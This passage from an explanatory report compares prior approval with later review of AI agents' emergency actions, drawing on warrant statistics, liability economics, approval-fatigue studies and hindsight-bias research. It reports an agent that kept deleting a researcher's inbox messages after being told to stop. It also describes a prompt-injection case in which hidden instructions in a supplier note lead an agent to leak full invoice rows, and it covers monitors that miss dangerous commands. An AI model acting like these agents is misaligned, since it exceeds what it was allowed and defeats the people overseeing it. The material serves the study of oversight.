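| Interception | 3,059 | 1 | 3,058 | 264 (8.6%) |
| Equipment interference | 3,036 | 8 | 3,028 | 565 (18.7%) |
| Both | 6,095 | 9 | 6,086 | 829 (13.6%) |

The judges refused about one warrant in 677. Nearly one in five hacking warrants was urgent, more than twice the share of interception warrants. This may be because the chance to get into a device can pass quickly.

These figures can't show whether judges are more lenient once surveillance has begun, because IPCO doesn't say how many of the nine refusals concerned urgent warrants. If all nine did, judges refused 1.1 per cent of urgent warrants and no ordinary ones, but if none did, they refused no urgent warrants and 0.17 per cent of ordinary ones.

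Refusals by urgency are known for one other power, intrusive surveillance, such as hiding a microphone in a home. Police obtained nine urgent authorisations for it, and the judges refused no applications, urgent or not. Nine cases are far too few to show whether refusal rates differ by urgency. No published report appears to give this breakdown for the larger categories. IPCO's *Annual Reports* page listed nothing for 2025 as of August 2026.

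Even a complete breakdown would need careful interpretation. If police mostly use the urgent route when someone's life is in danger, their urgent applications may be stronger, and judges would then refuse fewer of them without being less strict. Officers in a hurry may also write worse applications, which could lead to more refusals.

A low refusal rate overall can mean that the judges rarely look hard enough to find a problem. They hear only from the agency, because the person under surveillance can't be there to object. IPCO, whose funding is shrinking while demand for its work grows, reports that it recently cut both the number of Judicial Commissioners and the days they work, so the judges have less time between them. A busy judge may find it easier to approve a warrant than to explain a refusal, especially if an agency has warned of an attack.

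The same rate can also mean that agencies send in careful applications. Their lawyers know what the judges will accept and can drop weak cases beforehand. IPCO reports a "consistently high understanding" of the legal requirements among applicants, though it is describing a system it runs.

There is some evidence that the judges do more than sign. In 2024 they asked the applicant for clarification in 93 cases, compared with 13 refusals across all powers. In most of the 93, the agency supplied enough information or revised the application, and the judge approved it. Approval figures therefore miss some of the protection judges provide. If a judge has an agency drop two of the five phones from a warrant, for example, the warrant still counts as an approval. But there were more than 6,000 warrants, so the 93 cases do not rule out weak scrutiny of the rest.

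Revision is also less useful when the warrant is urgent, because the judge can remove the two phones only from that day on, and the agency has already been listening to them.

Judges sometimes refuse a request even after an agency has acted. An agency that has obtained confidential communications between a lawyer and a client needs a judge's permission to keep them for any purpose other than destroying them. According to IPCO, judges refused three of 144 such requests in 2024, or 2.1 per cent, although the agency already had the material. That is about 14 times the refusal rate for the warrants in the table, but the two groups are not really comparable, because the law protects lawyers' communications especially strongly and the rate is based on only three refusals.

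Sweden may eventually produce better evidence on live facial recognition. Police must submit a notification when they use the system, and a separate ordinance, *SFS 2026:815* (2026), requires it to state whether they started without a permit. If the authorities published these notifications with the permit decisions, anyone could compare how often urgent and ordinary applications fail. To tell whether applications succeed because they are careful or because scrutiny is weak, the authorities could also give some of the same files to a second judge who did not know the first judge's decision.

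## Is retrospective review weaker than prior approval?

Retrospective review is weaker than prior approval in four ways. First, it can't prevent the initial harm. When urgent surveillance starts before a judge rules on the warrant, for example, a refusal can only end it. Second, the reviewer has to judge something that has already been done. Third, the system may repeat the act before the review takes effect. Fourth, the threat of review deters only someone who responds to consequences. But prior approval delays the right actions along with the wrong ones, and the approvers may have stopped paying attention.

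### Harm that a later ruling cannot undo

The first harm matters more for some acts than for others. An office worker can probably catch up on the work lost to a mistaken isolation, but nobody can recall a message the recipient has already read. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, write that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late".

Live supervision doesn't always stop an AI agent that acts without approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

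A reviewer also has to decide whether to reverse an action rather than whether to allow it, and reversal has drawbacks of its own. Suppose an AI travel agent sees a storm warning at noon and cancels an employee's hotel booking. By six, the hotel has resold the room and the employee has found another. A manager who would have refused the cancellation at noon may sensibly let it stand at six.

That is a reasonable decision about the hotel, but it makes ratification poor evidence that the agent was right to cancel. It also favors whoever acts first, since the act may survive even if the reviewer disapproves. The British warrant figures can't show whether judges give way in this way.

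Reversal also has to be technically possible. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents to see which controls each one clearly described. Thirty-seven described records of what the agent did, six described points at which someone could stop it, two described a means of recovery, and one described a way for affected people to challenge the outcome. Most of the 63 were research papers, which have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, a customer who relied on such documents would often learn that the agent keeps a log but not whether anyone can repair the effects of its actions.

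### Repeats before the review takes effect

One faulty program can run on thousands of machines. If the faults occur independently and at a steady rate, the expected number of repeats is

*copies × fault rate × review window*

If 5,000 copies of an AI each isolated a healthy computer once in 10,000 hours, a review window of 30 days, or 720 hours, would allow 5,000 × 1/10,000 × 720 = 360 wrong isolations. A one-day window would allow 12.

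A customer with one copy would see the fault about once in 14 months and might put it down to bad luck. Across all the copies, it happens every two hours, so the vendor is much better placed than any customer to notice it, provided customers report their cases.

A fault can keep repeating until its correction takes effect. If the vendor finds the fault on the second day but customers don't install the update until the thirtieth, the fault still repeats 360 times. Boeing's MCAS remained in service for more than four months after the first 737 MAX crash while the company worked on a correction.

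The formula can badly underestimate the harm from a fault that one event triggers in many copies at once. An update to a popular backup program might make the program look like ransomware to all 5,000 copies on the same morning. The copies could then disconnect thousands of computers before anyone had read the first log, and even a review within a day would come too late for nearly all of those computers.

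Prior approval doesn't correct the detector either. It prevents only the repeated mistakes that approvers refuse. If they catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, 72 of the 360 wrong isolations still go through. And since each approver sees a single case, they may refuse the other 288 without anyone realising that the cases have a common cause.

### Who is deterred when the actor is software?

Retrospective review can prevent some harm if people expect it when they decide how to act. A pilot who deviates from a rule in an emergency knows that the FAA may demand a report, and so has a reason to deviate no further than necessary.

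The economist Steven Shavell analysed when such a threat is enough. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared legal liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused, with regulation, which imposes safety requirements beforehand. Liability corresponds roughly to retrospective review. Regulation is closer to advance limits than to approval of each act, but like approval it doesn't wait for harm. The choice, in his analysis, depends on four things:

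- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it might cause
- how likely the party is to escape a claim
- what each system costs to run

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, an encyclopedia entry, sets out the basic model. A party spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants to minimise the total expected cost:

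*x + p(x)h*

A party that must always pay for the harm faces the same sum, so it chooses the right amount of care without an inspector.

Suppose better testing would cost a software vendor €30,000 and cut the chance of an outage from 10 to 5 per cent. If the vendor must pay for the €1 million of damage an outage would do, testing saves it €50,000 on average, so it tests. Now suppose the vendor has only €400,000. It can't lose more than that, so testing saves it only €20,000 on average and is no longer worth the money. Shavell's 1986 paper on this difficulty is called *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

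A rich vendor may also skip the testing if it expects to escape half the claims, because the expected saving from testing falls to €25,000. Courts could restore the incentive by doubling the damages, but this wouldn't sway the poor vendor, which can't pay even the original sum. In a review of AI actions, the equivalent of an escaped claim is an isolation that leaves no usable record or that nobody examines.

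Software has no money or career to lose. Engineers may retrain it after a review, but the prospect of that review does not affect what the software does during the emergency. An approver's refusal, by contrast, stops any system that cannot act without permission, whatever motives it has, if any.

So review has to deter the people behind the software. Shavell mentions vicarious liability as one legal remedy for parties that can't pay. It makes someone with control over them pay instead. Here, those with control would be the vendor that builds the detector and the customer that sets its limits. They make the important decisions weeks or months before the emergency, such as which threshold to use and whether to exclude the computer that prints a ward's medicine labels.

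Dividing responsibility between the vendor and the hospital takes care, because if the vendor had to compensate the hospital in full for every wrong isolation, the hospital would have less reason to exclude the label printer. According to Shavell, the law usually handles this by denying compensation to victims who were careless themselves. A reviewer can do something similar by examining the hospital's settings as well as the vendor's detector.

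He also shows that a negligence rule gives a careful party no reason to do a risky thing less often, because a party pays only if it took too little care on the occasion in question. Similarly, if reviewers ask only whether each isolation met the agreed standard, a vendor could satisfy them every time while its software isolated far more computers than the threat required. The reviewers of heart implants missed unnecessary shocks in much the same way, by checking each shock against the programmed criteria.

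Deterrence can also go too far. A hospital that expected a lawsuit after every wrong isolation might switch off automatic containment and leave its patients' records exposed to attack. For activities that benefit society more than the firm, the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that authorities set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove liability for firms that comply.

Retrospective review has advantages over prior approval in some cases. When an agent wrongly isolates someone's computer, they usually notice because it stops working, and the reviewer can use their complaint to find the mistake. An organisation that reviews only complaints handles far fewer cases than one that must approve every emergency action in advance. But complaints won't reveal that an agent has quietly read someone's private files, and reviewing every emergency action means handling as many cases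 as approving them.

Shavell (1983) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally best. Liability alone fails when parties escape being sued or can't pay, and regulation alone fails because the regulator knows too little about the risk. This supports combining advance limits on emergency software with later review, so that the only safeguard isn't a penalty nobody can collect.

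### What does waiting cost?

Whether an organisation should ask first also depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm from mistakes. In an invented example, security software proposes 100 isolations a week, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong. Waiting for approval delays each of the 90, and the attacker does an average of 4 units of extra harm during each delay. The approver stops eight of the ten wrong ones. A wrong isolation does 10 units of harm, but staff can undo 7 of them if they catch it within a day.

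| Arrangement | Cost of delay | Cost of wrong isolations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval, stops 8 | 90 × 4 = 360 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 380 |
| Same-day review, catches 8 | 0 | 8 × 3 + 2 × 10 = 44 | 44 |
| Review too late to recover anything | 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 100 |

Approval prevents more of the harm from wrong isolations than either kind of review, but delaying the right ones does far more harm than this prevents. Even late review, which recovers nothing, leads to about a quarter as much total harm as approval. Approval would lead to less harm than same-day review only if the harm from each delay were below about 0.27, since 90 × 0.27 + 20 is roughly 44.

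Now suppose the software protects a factory, where a wrong isolation stops a machine and ruins a batch of medicine. Each mistake causes an irrecoverable loss of 100. With prior approval, the delays cost 360 and two wrong isolations cost 200, for a total of 560. With retrospective review, ten wrong isolations cost 1,000, however promptly someone reviews them. Prior approval is now the better choice, even though the delays cost the same as before.

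An organisation with both office laptops and a production line doesn't have to use one rule for all its machines. It could let the software isolate laptops immediately but require human approval before the software acts on the production line.

The example leaves out staff time, which could favour either method. Approving 100 isolations as they arise requires someone on duty day and night, while a reviewer can go through them in the morning. The example also assumes that the approver never refuses a correct isolation, and that the approver and the reviewer each catch 80 per cent of the mistakes. Evidence on how people approve the actions of AI agents suggests that 80 per cent is too high for approvers.

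### What a later reviewer can see

Approvers usually see one proposed step, and a harmful plan can consist of steps that look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

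A reviewer who reads the whole record can trace the rows from the invoices to the file and then to the auditor. The reviewer may also have the auditor's reply, an hour to think and a colleague to ask. It is harder to tell whether the record explains why the agent copied the rows.

Reviewers can also compare cases. An analyst asked to approve isolating a computer that is rapidly rewriting files will probably say yes, and that may be the right decision on the evidence available. Someone who reads a month of records might find 14 such isolations, all at the same hour and all caused by the same backup program. That pattern would show that the detector needs correcting, even though no approver made an obvious mistake.

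In principle, software could give approvers much of this information. Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction and shows the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one. In the invoice case, the screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. But an approver still can't see what happens afterwards, and in an emergency there may be no time to read the history.

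### How carefully people approve AI agents' actions

People who have to approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic published the largest experiment on it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, its programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

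An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. The check acts before the command runs, so it is a form of prior control, but it needs no human attention and takes very little time. Anthropic has since made it the default for many users.

The experiment is easier to interpret than statistics from ordinary use, because the experimenters know which commands are dangerous and can tell when an approval is a mistake. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, but that could be because nearly all the commands are harmless.

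The 13.6 per cent rate may not hold generally. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also sells the automated check that did better. And when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, its users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or efficiency, but they suggest that people read a proposal more carefully when it is larger and comes less often.

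Smaller studies found higher catch rates. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen and gave each volunteer 12 requests, six of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3 per cent when the screen added the exact details of the action, to 32.5 per cent when it also showed the user's restriction and a full log, and to 24.2 per cent when it linked the log to the consequences.

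The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, since each had only 20 volunteers. The better screens also had drawbacks. When the screen showed the consequences, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt, and volunteers approved 85.8 per cent of the safe requests, compared with 91.7 per cent.

Yan had people who don't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and referred only ten to the participant, including all seven. This group blocked 53.9 per cent, so nearly halving the number of prompts did not help participants block more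 of them.

A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group blocked a share of overreaching actions about 20 percentage points lower than the group asked to approve every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the assistant asked. When it did, participants approved two-thirds of the actions that overreached.

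Simple fatigue doesn't explain these results, since people with fewer prompts approved more. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel safer. Some may also have wanted the extra help. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Yan counted the call as overreach, but a real user might have been grateful for it.

| Study and arrangement | Harmful or overreaching requests | Share blocked |
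|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The lowest rate comes from the study in which bad requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but this is plausible because someone who has just seen three suspicious requests will look harder at the fourth. Most requests in everyday work are harmless, so Anthropic's rate may be more realistic for routine prompts.

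Outside the laboratory, many users stop approving individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent ran with automatic approval, which some products call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The analysis covers only reported cases, so it doesn't show how often approval fails.

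*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that attention is only part of the problem. Users also have their own work to do while supervising the agent, tend to trust automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. The position paper draws on earlier research, some of it about other kinds of automation. If it is right, retrospective reviewers are at risk too, because an analyst who no longer investigates attacks by hand will also find it harder to judge a log.

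An automated check can reduce the work of human approvers, but it can miss dangerous actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that the company's agent had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

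In the factory example, with a delay cost of 4, approval is worthwhile only if the approver stops more than 36 per cent of the wrong isolations. At the measured rates, the volunteers with the best screen would easily exceed that threshold, but Anthropic's testers would not. With the testers as approvers, approval would cost 360 + 8.64 × 100 = 1,224, compared with 1,000 for letting the software act. The delay would add 360 in costs, while the testers would prevent only 136 in losses.

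Mistaken refusals make prior approval look worse still. Even with the best screen, the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused about 14 per cent of the safe requests. If approvers refused the 90 correct isolations at the same rate, they would leave about 13 attacks running every week. At a cost of 50 each, that would add 650 to the total.

None of these studies involved emergencies, and a person woken once a month to approve an isolation may be more attentive than a programmer answering a fiftieth prompt. The studies also did not test how well the same people would have judged the same actions afterwards. An analyst who faces 600 logs every morning may well become inattentive too. In the office example, if a same-day reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, the cost of review would rise from 44 to about 90. Approval at the same catch rate would cost about 446,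 nearly all of it from delay.

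## Can a reviewer judge fairly once the outcome is known?

A retrospective reviewer usually knows how an emergency action turned out, which no approver could have known beforehand. That knowledge helps in deciding what to do next, but it can distort the reviewer's judgement of whether the action was reasonable. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew.

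Suppose security software estimates an 80 per cent chance of an attack and stops a machine in a medicine factory. The stop ruins a batch, and it turns out there was no attacker. A manager with hindsight bias says anyone could have seen that the alarm was false. A manager with outcome bias accepts that 80 per cent was a fair estimate but still calls the stop reckless because the batch was lost. If there had been an attacker, both would probably have praised the software, although it would have acted on the same evidence.

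### How an outcome comes to seem obvious

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so most of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been.

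Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the estimate for an outcome was higher among students who had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

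The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In another sample, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A reviewer reading a security log may similarly see an odd login at two in the morning as a clear warning if an attack followed, and as noise if none did.

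Fischhoff then told other students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told. In a third experiment, the closest to a reviewer's task, students who knew the ending had to guess what people who didn't know it had thought. The gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

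Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures in 2024 and 2025. It gives no sample sizes for the failures, so it is hard to tell how much they weaken the original finding. But the case for hindsight bias no longer depends on that one paper. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings.

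### Judging a decision by its result

Fischhoff's students had to estimate a probability, whereas Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants the probability so that any remaining effect would come from the outcome alone. In one of their cases, a physician decides that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

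Only 20 students took part, and each saw both versions of every case. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the difference between their ratings of the two versions. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of them whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings had still varied with the outcome.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count, so a reviewer can sincerely believe this and still be influenced by the outcome.

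Knowing the outcome affects professional reviewers too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, had 112 practising anaesthetists assess 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists didn't know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

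Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make a review fairer. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports that 42 anaesthetists who reviewed 48 mishaps using a standardised method tended to agree on whether the care had been appropriate. But reviewers who all know that a patient was permanently injured may all judge too harshly, and their agreement then makes the verdict look more reliable than it is.

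Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If a reviewer can't find out what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. The worse an AI system's records are, the more its reviewers will have to rely on outcomes.

### The same decision before and after a flood

The experiment that comes closest to comparing prior with retrospective judgement is by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They used a standard test in American negligence law, under which a party should take a precaution if

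*B < P × L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause.

Seventy-six Stanford students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and make the river flood. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Each student had to decide whether the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year, the point at which the operator was worth paying for.

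One group heard the evidence as members of a city committee that still had to make the decision. The other two groups heard it as jurors. In their version, the city had hired nobody, a barge had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery had sued. The judge told the jurors to consider only the information available when the city made its decision. He also warned one jury group about hindsight and asked its members to think of other ways events could have turned out.

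| Group | Students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| After the flood | 26 | 15 (57.7%) |
| After the flood, with the warning | 25 | 14 (56.0%) |

So the city could have followed the advice of three-quarters of the people who judged beforehand, and most of the people who judged afterwards would still have found it negligent.

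The students' estimates of the risk differed much less than their verdicts. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report imply about 9 per cent before the flood and 13 per cent after it. The verdicts differed so much because the evidence suggested a risk close to the 10 per cent threshold. One retired dock inspector, for example, remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years. Hindsight would probably matter less when the risk was obviously high or negligible.

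Some increase in the estimate would be correct for deciding what to do next winter. Suppose the city thought beforehand that the yearly risk was equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, which averages 10. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the true figure is 15, so the city should now give that figure a 75 per cent chance, and the average rises to 12.5. The increase is a good reason to hire an operator now, but it doesn't justify blaming anyone for not hiring one earlier. A reviewer who has to decide both whether an AI system's action was at fault and what should be done next time needs two estimates of the risk, one from before the outcome and one from after it.

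The experiment has limits. The participants were students who decided alone, and a trial, unlike a committee meeting, encourages people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the requirement that the bakery prove its case, a rule that might have helped the city. They concede that the committee group may have been the one that was wrong, since people can underestimate the risk of something that has never happened. Even then, it would be unfair to hold the city to a view of the risk shared by only about a quarter of the people who judged it beforehand.

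The main evidence that reviewers can be fair when they know the outcome comes from judges. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, gave 900 American judges hypothetical cases about whether police had enough evidence to justify a search. Some judges ruled beforehand, as they would on a warrant, and others ruled afterwards, knowing what the search had found. The two groups made similar rulings, even though knowing the result distorted the judges' estimates of how likely the search was to succeed.

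Lay people have done worse on similar questions. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment in which students and people called for jury service were more sympathetic to a man who complained of an illegal search if the police had found nothing. Legal training may explain the difference, but it doesn't always prevent hindsight bias. In *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often than judges who didn't know.

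Perhaps the type of question matters. Negligence depends on what someone could have foreseen, a judgment that hindsight distorts, whereas the legality of a search depends more on which facts the police already had. If so, reviewers of an automatic isolation would judge more fairly by asking whether the software had two independent signs of an attack than by asking whether the false alarm was foreseeable.

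### Bad decisions that turn out well

A good outcome can also hide a bad decision. In Caplan and colleagues' study, the same care looked better when the patient recovered. Baron and Hershey describe an earlier experiment in which nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed railing down. The nurses held the colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed than if nothing happened. They may have had some reason to, since a fall suggests that the patient was restless and the risk was higher. But a nurse who leaves the railing down every night needs correcting even if no one has fallen yet.

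The Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions*, which advises hospitals, describes a near miss as an acceptable outcome despite a significant lapse in care. Often nobody reviews near misses. As Baron and Hershey remark, governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. Even when somebody does review one, as after the Zurich controller's near miss in 2001, little may change.

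In an invented example, an AI agent restarts a hospital's database whenever it freezes, without first checking for unsaved records. It does this 200 times a year and loses data four times. If the hospital reviews only those four restarts, it may blame bad luck. If it reviews 20 restarts chosen at random, it will probably find no lost data, but a careful reviewer can see in every case that the agent didn't check for unsaved records.

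### The disaster that nobody sees

Emergency actions are especially hard to judge by results, because a successful one leaves little to see. If a car brakes hard and hits nothing, the passengers feel the jolt but can't see the crash that would have happened. If software isolates an infected computer, an analyst may find the malicious program, but not how far it would have spread. But if the software fails to act and the company loses its files, everyone can see the loss. A reviewer who counts only visible harm will therefore tend to think the software acts too often.

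Baron and Hershey used bets to test how learning the outcome of the rejected option affects people's judgment of a decision. Participants rated a man's decision to take a certain $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated it 15.1 if they learned that the bet would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. So people do give credit for an avoided loss if they are told about it, but after a real emergency nobody can tell them the result of the other choice. Baron and Hershey didn't run this test with their medical cases because the outcome of the treatment not chosen is usually unknown.

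People can also give too much credit for doing something. In another of their experiments, a woman has a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20 per cent. An X-ray detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy women. Among 1,000 such women, it would flag 40 of the 50 with cancer and 190 of the 950 without, so only 40 of the 230 flagged, or 17 per cent, would have the disease. Even a positive result can't justify immediate treatment, and since the X-ray has a cost and a danger of its own, the physician should not order it. Participants rated the decision on the same scale from −30 to 30:

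| Physician's decision | Woman has cancer | Woman has no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the X-ray (wrong) | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Doesn't order it (right) | −9.3 | −1.0 |

The outcome moved the ratings by 6 to 8 points, but ordering the pointless X-ray raised them by 18 to 20, so participants preferred the wrong decision with a bad outcome to the right decision with a good one. Most of them presumably didn't do the arithmetic, and a busy reviewer may not do it either. In an emergency review, the same preference would favour software that acts when waiting would have been better.

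### Which remedies work?

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little. Fischhoff's instruction reduced the effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2, and the judge's warning in the flood case made a difference of less than two percentage points. The flood experiment had only about 25 students in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, urging people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers has worked no better. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) rightly advises staff who review cases to consider what was known at the time, but this advice doesn't enable them to set the outcome aside.

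Having people write down reasons why things could have turned out differently has worked better than warning them. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which this reduced hindsight bias, but none in which it removed the bias, and they don't say how large the reduction was. The warning in their own study only asked jurors to think of alternatives, which may be why it failed. Before calling a false alarm obvious, a reviewer could be required to write down how a real attack might have produced the same signals.

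Hiding the outcome is the most promising remedy in principle, since people can't be swayed by what they don't know, but the direct evidence is thin. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that juries hold defendants liable less often when a court splits the trial into separate stages. However, courts don't split trials to hide the outcome, and jurors can infer from the lawsuit that an accident happened. The shift of about 30 points in Caplan and colleagues' study suggests how strongly outcomes may sway reviewers, but the study compared two known outcomes, so it didn't measure the effect of hiding the outcome.

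If an organisation reviews all AI actions or a random sample of them, the first reviewer can't infer from the existence of a case that something went wrong, as jurors can. The organisation also has to hide the outcome until that reviewer has written down a judgement, because people find it hard to disregard what they have seen. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* that even judges struggled to do so.

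The case file can also reveal the outcome. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) point out that hindsight bias can appear in written work such as Wikipedia articles. An analyst who summarises an incident after learning how it ended will probably select the details that fit the ending, so the first reviewer should work from the original log. Hiding the outcome is appropriate only for judging whether the action was justified. Someone deciding whether to reconnect a computer, for example, needs to know whether it is infected.

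Fixing the standard beforehand isn't enough either. The flood jurors had an exact standard of 10 per cent, but they had to estimate the probability themselves, and knowing the outcome biased their estimates. A standard should protect better if the probability is also on record. If the factory's rule lets software stop a machine when the probability of an attack is 80 per cent or above, and the log shows 84, the reviewer doesn't have to guess how likely an attack seemed. The software's estimate could still be wrong, but one false alarm can't show that. Outcomes are fair evidence when they come from a series of similar decisions. Among 100 stops at around 80 per cent, about 20 should be false alarms, and if 50 are, the software is overconfident.

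Reviewers can also compare the action with the probable result of waiting. Suppose stopping the factory's machine costs 100 and prevents an attack that would cost 300. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above one in three. It was therefore right to stop the machine if the chance was 80 per cent, when waiting had an expected cost of 240, and wrong if the chance was 20 per cent, when waiting had an expected cost of 60, whether or not there turned out to be an attacker.

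This is the same negligence formula that failed to prevent hindsight bias in the flood jurors. No experiment appears to have tested whether it makes reviewers fairer when someone sets all the figures in advance. The harm from waiting is the hardest figure to estimate, because a system that always acts at once produces no cases of waiting. The defibrillator trials could measure that harm because the researchers gave comparable patients different delays.

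## Can a reviewer find out what an AI system did and why?

A reviewer can judge an emergency action by the evidence available at the time only if somebody kept that evidence. Airliners carry flight recorders for this purpose, but a company that deploys an AI agent often decides for itself what to keep. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the basic task as reconstructing what happened and why, and calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

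### What the action record should contain

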